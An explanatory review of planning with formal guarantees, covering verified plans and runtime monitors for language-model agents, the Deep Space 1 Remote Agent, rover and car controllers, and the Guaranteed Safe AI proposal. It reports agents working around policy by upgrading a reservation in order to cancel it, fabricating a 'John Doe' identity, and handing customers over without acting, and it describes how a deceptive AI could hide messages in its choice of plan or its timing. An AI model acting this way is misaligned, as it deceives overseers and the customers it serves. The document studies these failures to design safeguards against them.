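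Soteria uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract gives a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy rule constrains the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown any part of it:

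∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Under this rule, the agent can call Cancel only if an earlier call to the tool No-Flown returned "true" for the same reservation. The rule resembles "delete only after notifying", but it also compares the arguments of different calls, which LTLf can't do directly because it has no variables. Other rules restrict where data can come from. For example, a refund amount must derive from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the agent can't invent it.

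A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's written policy. People then correct them and check the policy clause by clause for rules the draft left out.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

For each request, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are the stages of the procedure and whose edges are tool calls. Each edge can have a guard, a condition on earlier results that must be true before the agent takes that edge. The plan is closer to a policy than to a fixed sequence of actions because the next step depends on what the tools return.

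He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, among other cases. The plan has three steps:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise decline.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that every tool call satisfies its precondition, that every path through the plan satisfies every policy rule, and that the plan cannot get stuck, which requires every stage to be reachable and to have at least one edge whose guard is true.

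The translation makes policy rules checkable by adding a log for each relevant tool that records the position, arguments and result of every call. At each end point of the plan, Dafny has to prove that the logs satisfy the rules. In the faulty plan, the path that ends in a cancellation has one entry in the log for Cancel and none in the log for No-Flown, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner, which can then add the missing check before the plan can affect a reservation.

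The planner can also use sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the planner had sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

These proofs depend on the tools behaving as their contracts describe. Plans also can't contain loops. If the planner has no fully verified plan after its retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one, so some tasks begin without a complete proof.

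### Monitoring the agent

The agent receives the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps but doesn't have to follow it. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of the run and checks whether the updated record would break any rule. If so, it blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can use the flowchart to find another way to proceed. The monitor checks only this one record, so it needs no theorem prover and adds almost no delay. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

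This monitor doesn't calculate whether the agent can still finish, so it isn't a shield. In the data store, it would allow a verified deletion before the move. It also can't prevent violations by omission. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An agent that stops after writing breaks this rule, though no single call does. The verified plan includes the required step on every path, and the monitor checks for unfinished duties when the task ends.

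### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an agent without safeguards and with three existing systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check written rules during the run. Soteria had no violations of the written rules with any of the four language models tested, a result that none of the alternatives achieved on any benchmark.

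The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first with Soteria and then with the best alternative.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

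Some of these gains come from the plan prompting the agent to act. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one, whereas with Soteria it made a change in all of them.

The Toolathlon results are much weaker. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed eight, all within the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks in total with Soteria than without it. Many of the violations were failures to take a precaution, such as reading a file back, so a user who cares only about the finished file might prefer the unprotected agent.

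Most of the results come from a single attempt at each task. When the team repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 percent. The confidence intervals overlapped, so for this model the advantage in completed tasks may be small. The difference in violations was clearer, since Soteria had none and AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

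Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Compared with running without safeguards, it raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it reduced the cost for Claude Opus 4.6 from 97 to 43 cents.

### Did the plan or the monitor prevent the violations?

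He and colleagues also tested Soteria on the airline tasks by adding its parts one at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks with no violation, followed by the percentage completed with no violation.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74 / 44 | 54 / 32 |
| With verification | 80 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80 / 50 | 58 / 38 |
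| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 100 / 60 | 100 / 62 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, verification alone prevented violations in only three more tasks out of 50. Ten tasks still had violations, and adding the monitor eliminated them. Almost all plans with sub-plans passed verification, so bad plans can't explain most of those ten tasks. The agent must often have departed from good plans.

The monitor didn't reduce the number of completed tasks in this experiment. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 percent of tasks without the monitor and 60 percent with it, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 62 percent in both cases. These figures include tasks completed with violations. The results suggest that an agent with a plan can usually recover from a blocked call. But the team didn't test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the recovery is due to the plan.

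### What zero violations leaves out

The monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a working monitor should produce a count of zero. That result doesn't show that the rules express the airline's policy. The researchers spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark and ended up with 24 for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. They report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results. In a real deployment, the agent would have worked under the faulty rules until somebody noticed.

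The published rules still seem to have gaps. The airline pays 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 dollars for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount for both, so an agent could pay the higher rate for a delay. For a retail order, the agent may make certain changes only while the order is "pending". Any earlier lookup with that status satisfies the formula, even if a later one shows that the order has gone out. This is the same mistake as accepting an old verification in the data store after a newer one has failed.

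In a more worrying example, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify, so an agent without safeguards upgraded it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. He et al. describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The agent broke the written rules because it didn't check for flown segments. If it had done so and looked up the upgraded reservation before cancelling, it would apparently have satisfied all 24 rules.

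### When blocking doesn't lead to safe completion

Other evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions does little good. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a verifier blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

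The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmark. Some agents acted directly. Others used the same model in three roles: choosing the next step, proposing an action, and verifying that action. The verifier could reject an action up to three times in a turn, after which the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

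Agents without a verifier safely completed between 0 and 2.6 percent of tasks, compared with 0 to 5.3 percent for agents with one, so blocking can't be the main reason for the low figures. The overall success rate, which includes unsafe completions, also changed little when the researchers added a verifier. Tasks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the verifier rejected something and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3 percent when there were no rejections or errors. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

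The 94 percent figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. In the same domain, 93.7 percent of that model's runs contained made-up data, such as a false customer identity. If the verifier had caught nearly all violations of this kind, that share would have been much lower, so the two figures probably count different things.

The verifier missed errors partly because it was instructed to approve every tool call that searches for a customer. In one run without a verifier, a customer refused to give identifying details, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier following those instructions would have approved the search. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing this kind of judgement with a program that checks whether each identifier came from an earlier result.

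### Does planning ahead explain the difference?

Planning ahead probably explains part of it. The agents in Sah and colleagues' study chose one step at a time, so after a rejection they had no verified route to the goal. In Soteria's retail experiment, Soteria raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed from 53.5 percent to 90.4 percent, while the three other safeguards lowered it to between 35.1 and 44.7 percent.

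But the two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Soteria's models were much more capable. Even without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini completed 34 percent of the airline tasks within the rules, while neither of Sah and colleagues' models reached 1 percent. Soteria's monitor also evaluates formulas, and it never lets a call through just because it has rejected too many others.

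The studies don't count the same violations either. Sah and colleagues required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. None of Soteria's airline or retail rules covers confirmation, which happens in the conversation rather than in a tool call. Soteria's authentication rule for retail requires only that the agent run one of two identity searches before it changes anything, so a search for "John Doe" would satisfy it. Some of the runs that Sah and colleagues counted as unsafe might therefore have satisfied Soteria's rules.

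A fairer test would keep the model, the rules and the monitor the same and change only the plan. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for groups of language-model agents that share resources and exchange messages. Such groups can deadlock, with each agent waiting for another and none able to continue. A language model wrote a coordination protocol for each of 48 tasks, and a model checker searched it for deadlocks and other faults within set limits. When the checker found a fault, the language model used the failing sequence of steps to repair the protocol. All 48 protocols passed after at most four repairs.

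With Xia and colleagues' monitor in both cases, agents deadlocked in 31.1 percent of runs with unverified protocols and 14.1 percent with verified ones, so verification helped beyond what the monitor could do alone. The verified protocols contained no deadlocks within the limits of the check, so the remaining deadlocks had another cause. The monitor checks that agents use only the permitted channels and locks, but not that they take steps in the right order. In a separate comparison, 8.8 percent of monitored runs still ended in deadlock because agents departed from that order. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in the protocol and reject steps taken out of turn.

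## Where has planning with guarantees been used in safety-critical systems?

When software controls a spacecraft or a car, the program that carries out a plan needs as much scrutiny as the plan. In 1999, NASA gave planning software control of a space probe, and within a day the software got stuck because of a fault in the code that executed its plans. Later projects with rovers and cars show how hard it is to build a model that is both small enough to analyse and detailed enough to trust.

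### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including Remote Agent, a program that planned the probe's activities on board. Ground teams normally write a detailed, timed list of commands for every activity. With Remote Agent, they sent goals instead, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and the software worked out the commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes the software's main parts. A planner turned the goals and a model of the probe's constraints into a schedule. An executive translated the schedule into commands and monitored progress. A diagnosis program inferred which components had failed and suggested repairs.

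The team relied on tests to show that all this worked. They tried about 200 variations of the planner's initial state and goals, and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. They did most of this on simplified simulators, because one of the most realistic test systems allowed only ten tests in four weeks. As a separate protection for the probe, a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault-protection software could switch Remote Agent off.

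Late in the preparations, in early 1999, most of the new faults the team found were cases in which the planner worked correctly but didn't find a plan within its time limit. The testers had assumed that the probe would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. New limits from the mission's managers had also forced the team to compress a six-day scenario into two days, which left less slack between activities. The team designed the new scenario to avoid the hardest combinations and ran 88 more tests. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

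Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. Its first search for a plan went differently than in the ground tests because the file of asteroid goals on the probe differed from the one on the test system. The planner had correctly solved a slightly different task. Nayak and colleagues fairly present this as evidence that it could handle last-minute changes, although this change was unintended.

### A deadlock in flight

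The next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine. The plan was fine, but two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The fault arose in three steps:

1. One task checks a counter to see whether a new event has occurred, and finds none.
2. Before the task goes to sleep, an event occurs and the counter goes up.
3. The task goes to sleep anyway, because it has already made its check.

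The other task needed a signal that the sleeping task would have sent after waking, so neither could continue. This deadlock happens only if the event falls in the tiny gap between the check and the sleep. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that more than 300 hours of system-level testing never triggered the fault. In an article by McHale, Nicola Muscettola, one of Remote Agent's developers, put the number of runs on Earth at about 3,000.

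This was a liveness failure. Remote Agent sent no forbidden command, so a monitor that only blocks such commands would not have prevented it. The probe did not appear to be in danger, and the team stopped the experiment after meeting about 70 percent of its objectives.

They wrote a correction the same day, but the mission's managers declined to send it to the probe because nobody had tested it enough. The team instead designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and ran it that Friday with the faulty code still in place, since the fault was unlikely to recur. The fault did not recur, and Remote Agent met all its objectives. However, some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine, so Remote Agent's record of the probe's state became wrong, though this turned out to be harmless.

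### What formal analysis had already found

Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had analysed another part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. In this part, tasks could reserve the conditions they depended on, such as a camera being on. If a reserved condition failed, the executive had to tell every task that relied on it:

□(broken → ◇informed)

The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of program code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most about 20 seconds. The work exposed five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later fault in flight, a gap between a check and a sleep. The researchers proposed a fix that prevents anything else from happening between the check and the sleep.

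After this analysis ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that their goal was to evaluate the method, and they had not been given the task or the resources to check the whole executive. Running SPIN took little effort, but writing the model took about 12 person-weeks.

After the failure, the group tried to find the fault over a weekend without talking to the team that had already diagnosed it. They knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines without being told where the suspected fault was, and by Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock. The experiment wasn't a fully independent test of the method, because some of the readers and some of the modellers recognised the pattern from 1997.

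### Rovers and other robots

In *Application of Correct-by-Construction Principles for a Resilient Risk-Aware Architecture*, McGhan and Murray call Remote Agent perhaps the most comprehensive demonstration of such autonomy in space up to 2015, but note that it ran briefly and under very controlled conditions. They wanted future spacecraft to use policies that software synthesises from rules, and their tool for this was TuLiP (Temporal Logic Planning). This Python toolbox takes a finite model, assumptions about the environment and rules in the GR(1) fragment of LTL, and synthesises a controller that satisfies the rules.

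They tried it on a small rover problem with five locations and three obstacles. Some locations had two routes between them, a short one that saved energy but passed close to the obstacles and a longer one that kept clear of them. The model stored energy and risk as whole numbers so the rules could limit both. This was a proof of concept and did not yet work in real time.

The guarantee depends heavily on the risk estimates. TuLiP can represent an action with several possible outcomes but not the probability of each, so someone has to assign a risk to each route. If the estimate for the short route is too low, the policy stays within the risk limit in the model while the real rover takes a much greater risk. McGhan and Murray write that the uncertainty of unexplored environments rules out any guarantee of correct behaviour, even with correct-by-construction policies.

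NASA has also used planning without such proofs. In December 2025, its Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that engineers had planned with the help of a language model. The engineers checked these drives in simulation.

Other tools try to make the rules easier to write. LTLMoP, for example, accepts robot goals in structured English, according to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026). Formulas written by hand can be wrong, as an example in the same tutorial shows. An office robot must avoid a floor coated with epoxy, which should be written □¬epoxy. The tutorial instead gives ¬□epoxy, which only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy floor all the time, so a robot that leaves the floor once satisfies it.

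### Automated cars

Test drives alone can hardly show that an automated car is safe. *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (Krook, 2022) cites an estimate that a car would have to drive 255 million miles without a fatality before its developers could be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver in the United States. They might have to repeat those miles after correcting the software. In his doctoral research at Chalmers University of Technology, Krook studied whether formal methods could provide some of the missing evidence for tactical planners, which decide what a car does over the next few seconds or minutes, such as when to change lanes.

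Krook's most practical result was a supervisor that decides when a car should give up its journey and stop. The car drives between two car parks while a separate program keeps calculating routes to a safe stopping place near the road. If the satellite positioning fails, or the ordinary planners don't supply a new path before the current one ends, the supervisor must switch to one of these routes. Krook and his co-authors designed the supervisor by hand, modelled it together with the rest of the car, and used SPIN to prove that the model followed their LTL rules. They then ran the supervisor in simulation and in a real vehicle and found no errors, though these tests were not exhaustive. The method's weak point was that it relied on people to keep the model and the real program consistent.

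Synthesis caused more trouble. Engineers had written a lane-change program with a fault that was very hard to correct by hand, and Krook and his co-authors used a synthesis tool, Supremica, to generate a patch. The patch satisfied all the rules, but only by restricting the inputs that the program could receive. A planner can't choose what its sensors report, so the patch was useless. This happened because the researchers had reused a model that didn't separate what the planner controls from what the environment controls. In the data store, the equivalent would be a controller that ensures a verified backup by forbidding Verify to fail.

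They noticed the problem only because Supremica could express the patch as extra conditions on the existing program. The simplest alternative was an automaton with 700 states, too many for anyone to reasonably inspect. Krook found that a synthesised controller is very hard to understand once it has more than about 20 closely connected states. It is also hard to anticipate how several rules will interact, even when each one is clear.

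A synthesised controller can also do something useful that no rule requires. For example, a controller for the data store might notify the owner before every deletion. If she later adds an unrelated rule and reruns the synthesis, the new controller may stop notifying her. It would still be correct by construction, because the specification never required notification.

Krook proposes using the proof as one step in a safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use. The proof shows that the car will not crash if its sensors, planner and actuators all behave as their models describe and the environment matches its model. Engineers need separate evidence that each real component fits its model. For instance, if the model assumes that the sensors detect every stationary car within 100 metres, engineers have to show that they do. They still need to run tests, but they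 can use the proof's assumptions to work out what the tests have to establish.

### Turning continuous motion into finite states

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the search and synthesis algorithms described so far need a finite number of states. Engineers therefore group many real states into one abstract state. In *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, Krook (2019) names the choice of grouping and the difficulty of inspecting the result as the two main limitations of synthesis.

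A fine grouping makes detailed rules such as "keep a safe distance" easy to write, but it produces a huge model. When Krook and his co-authors modelled two cars on a circular road, Supremica came close to its memory limit with a road only 100 steps long. The controller also worked only for that road with exactly one other car. A coarser model treated a whole path as a single position and recorded only whether the car was moving or stopped. Its controller worked for paths of any length, but the engineers had to show by other means that the car would not overshoot the end of a path.

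To see what can go wrong, take a simple model of a car from Krook's 2022 thesis. Its position is *d* metres, its speed is *v* metres per second, and every two seconds the controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −0.5 and 0.5:

d′ = d + 2v + 2u

v′ = v + 2u

The current path ends at d = 0, and the car must not pass that point until another program has planned the next path. An obvious abstraction with two states, "on the current path" and "past the end", puts a car standing still at d = −4 in the same state as a car doing 2 metres per second at d = −1. The first car can stay where it is indefinitely, but the second will pass the end within one step, reaching d = −1 + 4 − 1 = 2 even if it brakes as hard as possible.

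If the abstract model allows waiting in this state, a controller can be correct in the model and still drive the real car off its path. If it doesn't allow waiting, the planner may find no solution even for a stationary car. The abstraction has to separate these two cases, and the boundary between them depends on both position and speed. A car travelling at 1 metre per second needs 1 metre to stop, and a car travelling at 2 metres per second needs 4 metres.

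For an abstraction to be sound for synthesis, a controller that satisfies the rules in the abstract model must correspond to one that satisfies them in the detailed model. For verification, any violation in the detailed model must also appear in the abstract one. An abstraction can be sound without being useful. For example, a model with a single state that always leads back to itself may describe a system correctly, but it can't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

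Bisimulation can produce a sound grouping automatically. Two states belong to the same group if the same facts are true in both and both can reach the same groups in one step. An algorithm starts by grouping the states according to their facts. If some states in a group can reach another group in one step and the rest can't, it splits the group, and it repeats this until no splits are left to make. The result preserves every LTL formula. For the simple car, however, Krook stopped the algorithm once the remaining splits were tiny, and by then it had produced too many groups to be useful.

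The number of groups falls sharply if the abstraction ignores how many steps a move takes. Such an abstraction still preserves every LTL formula without the operator ○ ("next"), which none of the safe-stop supervisor's rules used. But the abstract model doesn't track time, because one step could represent a millisecond or an hour. If a planned path expires after a minute, engineers have to add a clock to the detailed model before they abstract it.

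Krook and co-authors extended this method to systems with disturbances, such as a car that may travel up to 0.25 metres less than expected in each step. They proved that a controller for a rule without ○ exists in the abstract model exactly when one exists in the detailed model, and showed how to construct the detailed controller from the abstract one. Their program handles only systems with linear equations like those above, so it would need further work to handle more complicated vehicles.

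The Remote Agent analysis had no such proof. Havelund and colleagues simplified the code by judgement. To model the flight fault, they replaced an unlimited event counter with one that cycled through 0, 1 and 2, so three new events would look the same as none. Every error they found in the 1997 model was also in the real code, but if SPIN had found nothing, the code could still have contained errors that the simplification removed. They later built a tool that replaced the counters with facts such as "these two counters are equal" and used an automated prover to ensure that the simplified program was a sound approximation.

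### Rules with times and distances

LTL can require a car to stop eventually, but it has no direct way to require the car to stop within ten seconds or to stay two metres from an obstacle. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators have time intervals. For example:

- **□[0,60] (distance ≥ 2):** the car stays at least two metres from the obstacle for the next 60 seconds.
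- **□(signal lost → ◇[0,10] (speed ≤ 0.1)):** whenever the car loses its positioning signal, it practically comes to a halt within ten seconds.

STL also assigns each run a robustness value, which measures how well the run satisfies a rule. For "distance ≥ 2", the robustness at any moment is the distance minus 2. For □ it is the lowest value in the interval, and for ◇ it is the highest. If the car's closest approach to the obstacle is 2.3 metres, the first rule has a robustness of 0.3. At 1.5 metres, the robustness is −0.5 and the car has broken the rule.

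This number gives engineers a safety margin. With a robustness of 0.3, the first rule would still hold if the car always stayed within 0.3 metres of its planned position. A yes-or-no answer would not distinguish this plan from one that clears the obstacle by a millimetre.

The extra detail makes synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues write that verification and synthesis are generally decidable for LTL but undecidable for STL. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps the time intervals but uses facts that are either true or false, so planners can still work with finite graphs and games. For STL, engineers often use numerical optimisation to look for a path with positive robustness. Checks at separate moments can also miss a violation, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres between measurements a tenth of a second apart.

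### When does the approach fit?

These projects suggest six conditions for using planning with guarantees. People must know what the actions do and be able to write down the rules. The agent must be able to observe the facts that the rules mention. The model must be small enough to analyse, and the planner must have enough time to produce a plan. There must also be a safe fallback for when there is no plan or the model turns out to be wrong.

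The last condition needs its own planning. Deep Space 1 could simply switch Remote Agent off, but a car on a motorway needs an escape route that is ready before anything fails. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) point out in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that a rule requiring such a route at every moment needs a branching-time logic, which describes a tree of possible futures, instead of LTL.

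The table applies the six conditions to typical versions of five kinds of AI system.

| Condition | Warehouse robot | Automated car | Customer-service agent | Coding agent | Open-ended research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known action effects | Mostly | For the car, but not for other road users | Mostly, if the tools are reliable | For file operations, but not for running new code | Rarely |
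| Observable state | Mostly | Partly | Company records, but not the truth of what customers write | Local files, but often not remote systems | Rarely |
| Rules that can be written | Yes | Partly, since traffic rules need exceptions | Mostly, for tool calls | For permissions, but seldom for the whole task | Only for limits on access and resources |
| Manageable size | Yes, with a map divided into zones | Only for narrow decisions | Yes, for one request at a time | Only for permissions | No |
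| Time to plan | Usually | Very little, so engineers must prepare most of the policy in advance | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Safe fallback | Stop and call a person | Reach a safe stopping place | Hand over to a person | Discard the changes, if the agent works on an isolated copy | Pause, if nothing irreversible has happened |

Warehouse robots are the best fit for planning with guarantees, especially where people stay out of their area. Yin and colleagues note that for many robots and factories a finite model is sufficient at the level of tasks, because other controllers handle the detailed movement. The robot's planner can then use a model of zones, shelves and charging points. If people walk freely through the warehouse, the planner has to allow for whatever they might do, as a car's planner does.

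Planning with guarantees suits well-defined parts of automated driving, such as deciding when to start a safe stop. A guarantee for all of a car's driving would require a model of every relevant road user and situation, and sensors that reliably detect them.

Many of a customer-service agent's important actions are calls to a few known tools, and there is no continuous motion to abstract. Guarantees can therefore cover rules such as "cancel only after checking the reservation", but it is hard to guarantee that a customer is telling the truth or that a reply isn't misleading.

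A coding agent satisfies the conditions only at its boundaries, where rules can state which files it may change and require tests to pass and a person to approve the code before it is deployed. No algorithm can decide what an arbitrary program will do, so a planner can't treat "run this new program" as an action with known effects. Running the program in an isolated copy of the system helps because it limits what the program can affect, whatever it does.

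Planning with guarantees is least suited to open-ended research agents. Such an agent may be looking for facts or methods that nobody knows yet, so people can't list its possible states or the effects of its actions in advance. They can still plan and verify fixed procedures within the project, such as a sequence of steps for a laboratory robot, and they can limit the agent's access to money, equipment and networks. These limits restrict what the agent can do through those channels, but they don't show that its conclusions are correct or that nobody could use them to cause harm.

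## Could planning with guarantees make general-purpose AI safe?

Every planner described so far works on tasks that someone has modelled in advance. Some researchers want to use the same combination of model, specification and proof to control AI systems that could do almost any intellectual work, including systems that nobody trusts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this idea and describes it most fully. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors.

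Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, for example, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A system might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

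### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **The world model** predicts what would happen in the world after each possible output of the AI. It is a broader version of a planner's domain model, and can include probabilities, continuous quantities and outcomes about which it makes no prediction.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. "Safety" has its everyday meaning here, so the specification can also require that something good happens.
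- **The verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification in the world model. This can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model is necessary because most harms are consequences of an output rather than part of it. Without a model of the world, a program can check that an agent never outputs "delete", but it can't check that the agent never loses the owner's data, because that requires a model of what deletion does.

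Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels in different columns aren't comparable.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
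| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
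| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

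They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. For formal proofs they think level 9 is enough, because people who understand the program that checks a proof don't have to read the proof itself. That program can be a few hundred lines long.

A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. In the first version of the data store, the proof that "move, delete" reaches the goal was at level 9, but the specification had no rule about backups.

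### Where a planner fits

Dalrymple and colleagues describe automated planners as "self-verifying" because a planner can output a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies a safety specification. In a deterministic model, a verifier can check the plan directly, but a claim that no plan exists needs a certificate.

This is very different from verifying a neural network. A large language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a proof that it behaves well would have to cover every input it might receive. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), largely agrees, but replies that the approach needs a proof about each output, however the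 AI produced it, rather than proofs about the weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why this should be easier. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Similarly, people may be able to understand a model of the world even if they can't understand the AI that acts in it. But the proof covers only the outputs that pass through the verifier, so it shows nothing about the AI's goals.

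### An untrusted solver and a trusted checker

The proposal takes an arrangement that already works for planning and extends it to far more capable systems:

1. People write the world model and the specification, with help from AI, and audit both.
2. A powerful AI, isolated from the outside world, searches for a solution and a proof that the solution satisfies the specification.
3. A small program checks the proof. If the check fails, nobody uses the solution.
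4. If it succeeds, the solution goes into use. A runtime monitor compares what happens with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree.

The program in step 3 is often called a gatekeeper. It can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Since the gatekeeper checks the proof, the search for it can use any method, even an AI that is trying to deceive its operators.

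A proof may be practical only for a short period. Ammann addresses this with a design in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simple backup controller stands by. Suppose the advanced controller drives a car and the backup can only brake to a stop. The verifier has to prove only that braking will still work a step or two from now, not that the advanced controller will always drive safely. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over while there is still room to stop.

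A deceptive AI could also hide a message in its choice among correct solutions. In the data store example, back-up can be repeated any number of times before the deletion, so without a limit on length, an AI could encode any message in the number of repetitions. If the specification requires the plan to obey the deletion rule and be as short as possible, three plans remain. The AI can return one of these or no plan, and this choice among four options can convey two bits. Under the five temporal rules used earlier, only "back-up, verify, move, delete" remains, so the AI can convey one bit by returning that plan or none.

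Ammann proposes that the AI should prove its solution is the only correct one, or that designers should at least limit how much information the choice of solution can carry. Proving uniqueness takes more work than proving validity, because the AI must rule out every alternative. A reader of her response also noted that the AI could send information through the time or energy it uses, which a proof about the plan wouldn't cover.

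### Can anyone model people, biology or society?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong proofs need a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the initial state of everything relevant. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about proposals to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. He says they would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of our RNA does.

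Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. A model is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. To show that a virus can't infect people, she writes, it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a human body. This check would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

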